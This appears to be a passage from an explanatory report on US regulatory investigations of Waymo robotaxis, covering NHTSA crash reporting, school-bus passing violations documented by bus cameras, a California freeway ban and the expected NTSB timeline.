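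NHTSA's standing order on crash reports would not have revealed these violations, because the cars hit nothing. The order did apply on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Hidden spaces like that limit how fast a robot can safely drive. According to NHTSA, which opened a separate investigation, Waymo reported minor injuries. Much of the evidence for the school-bus violations came from cameras on the buses. They recorded the signals and the passing car independently of the taxi's software, so they could show that the software's description of the street was wrong.

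Such investigations do not always lead to further action. NHTSA opened one of Waymo in May 2024 after 22 reports of collisions and possible traffic violations. It closed the case after 14 months, citing two recalls and its analysis of the data, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). State regulators can act faster. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered active construction zones, and the company then stopped driving on freeways across the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

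The NTSB's inquiry into the school-bus violations will probably take longer. Koopman expects a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). The NTSB can only recommend changes, whereas NHTSA can demand a new or broader recall if its query finds the first fix inadequate.
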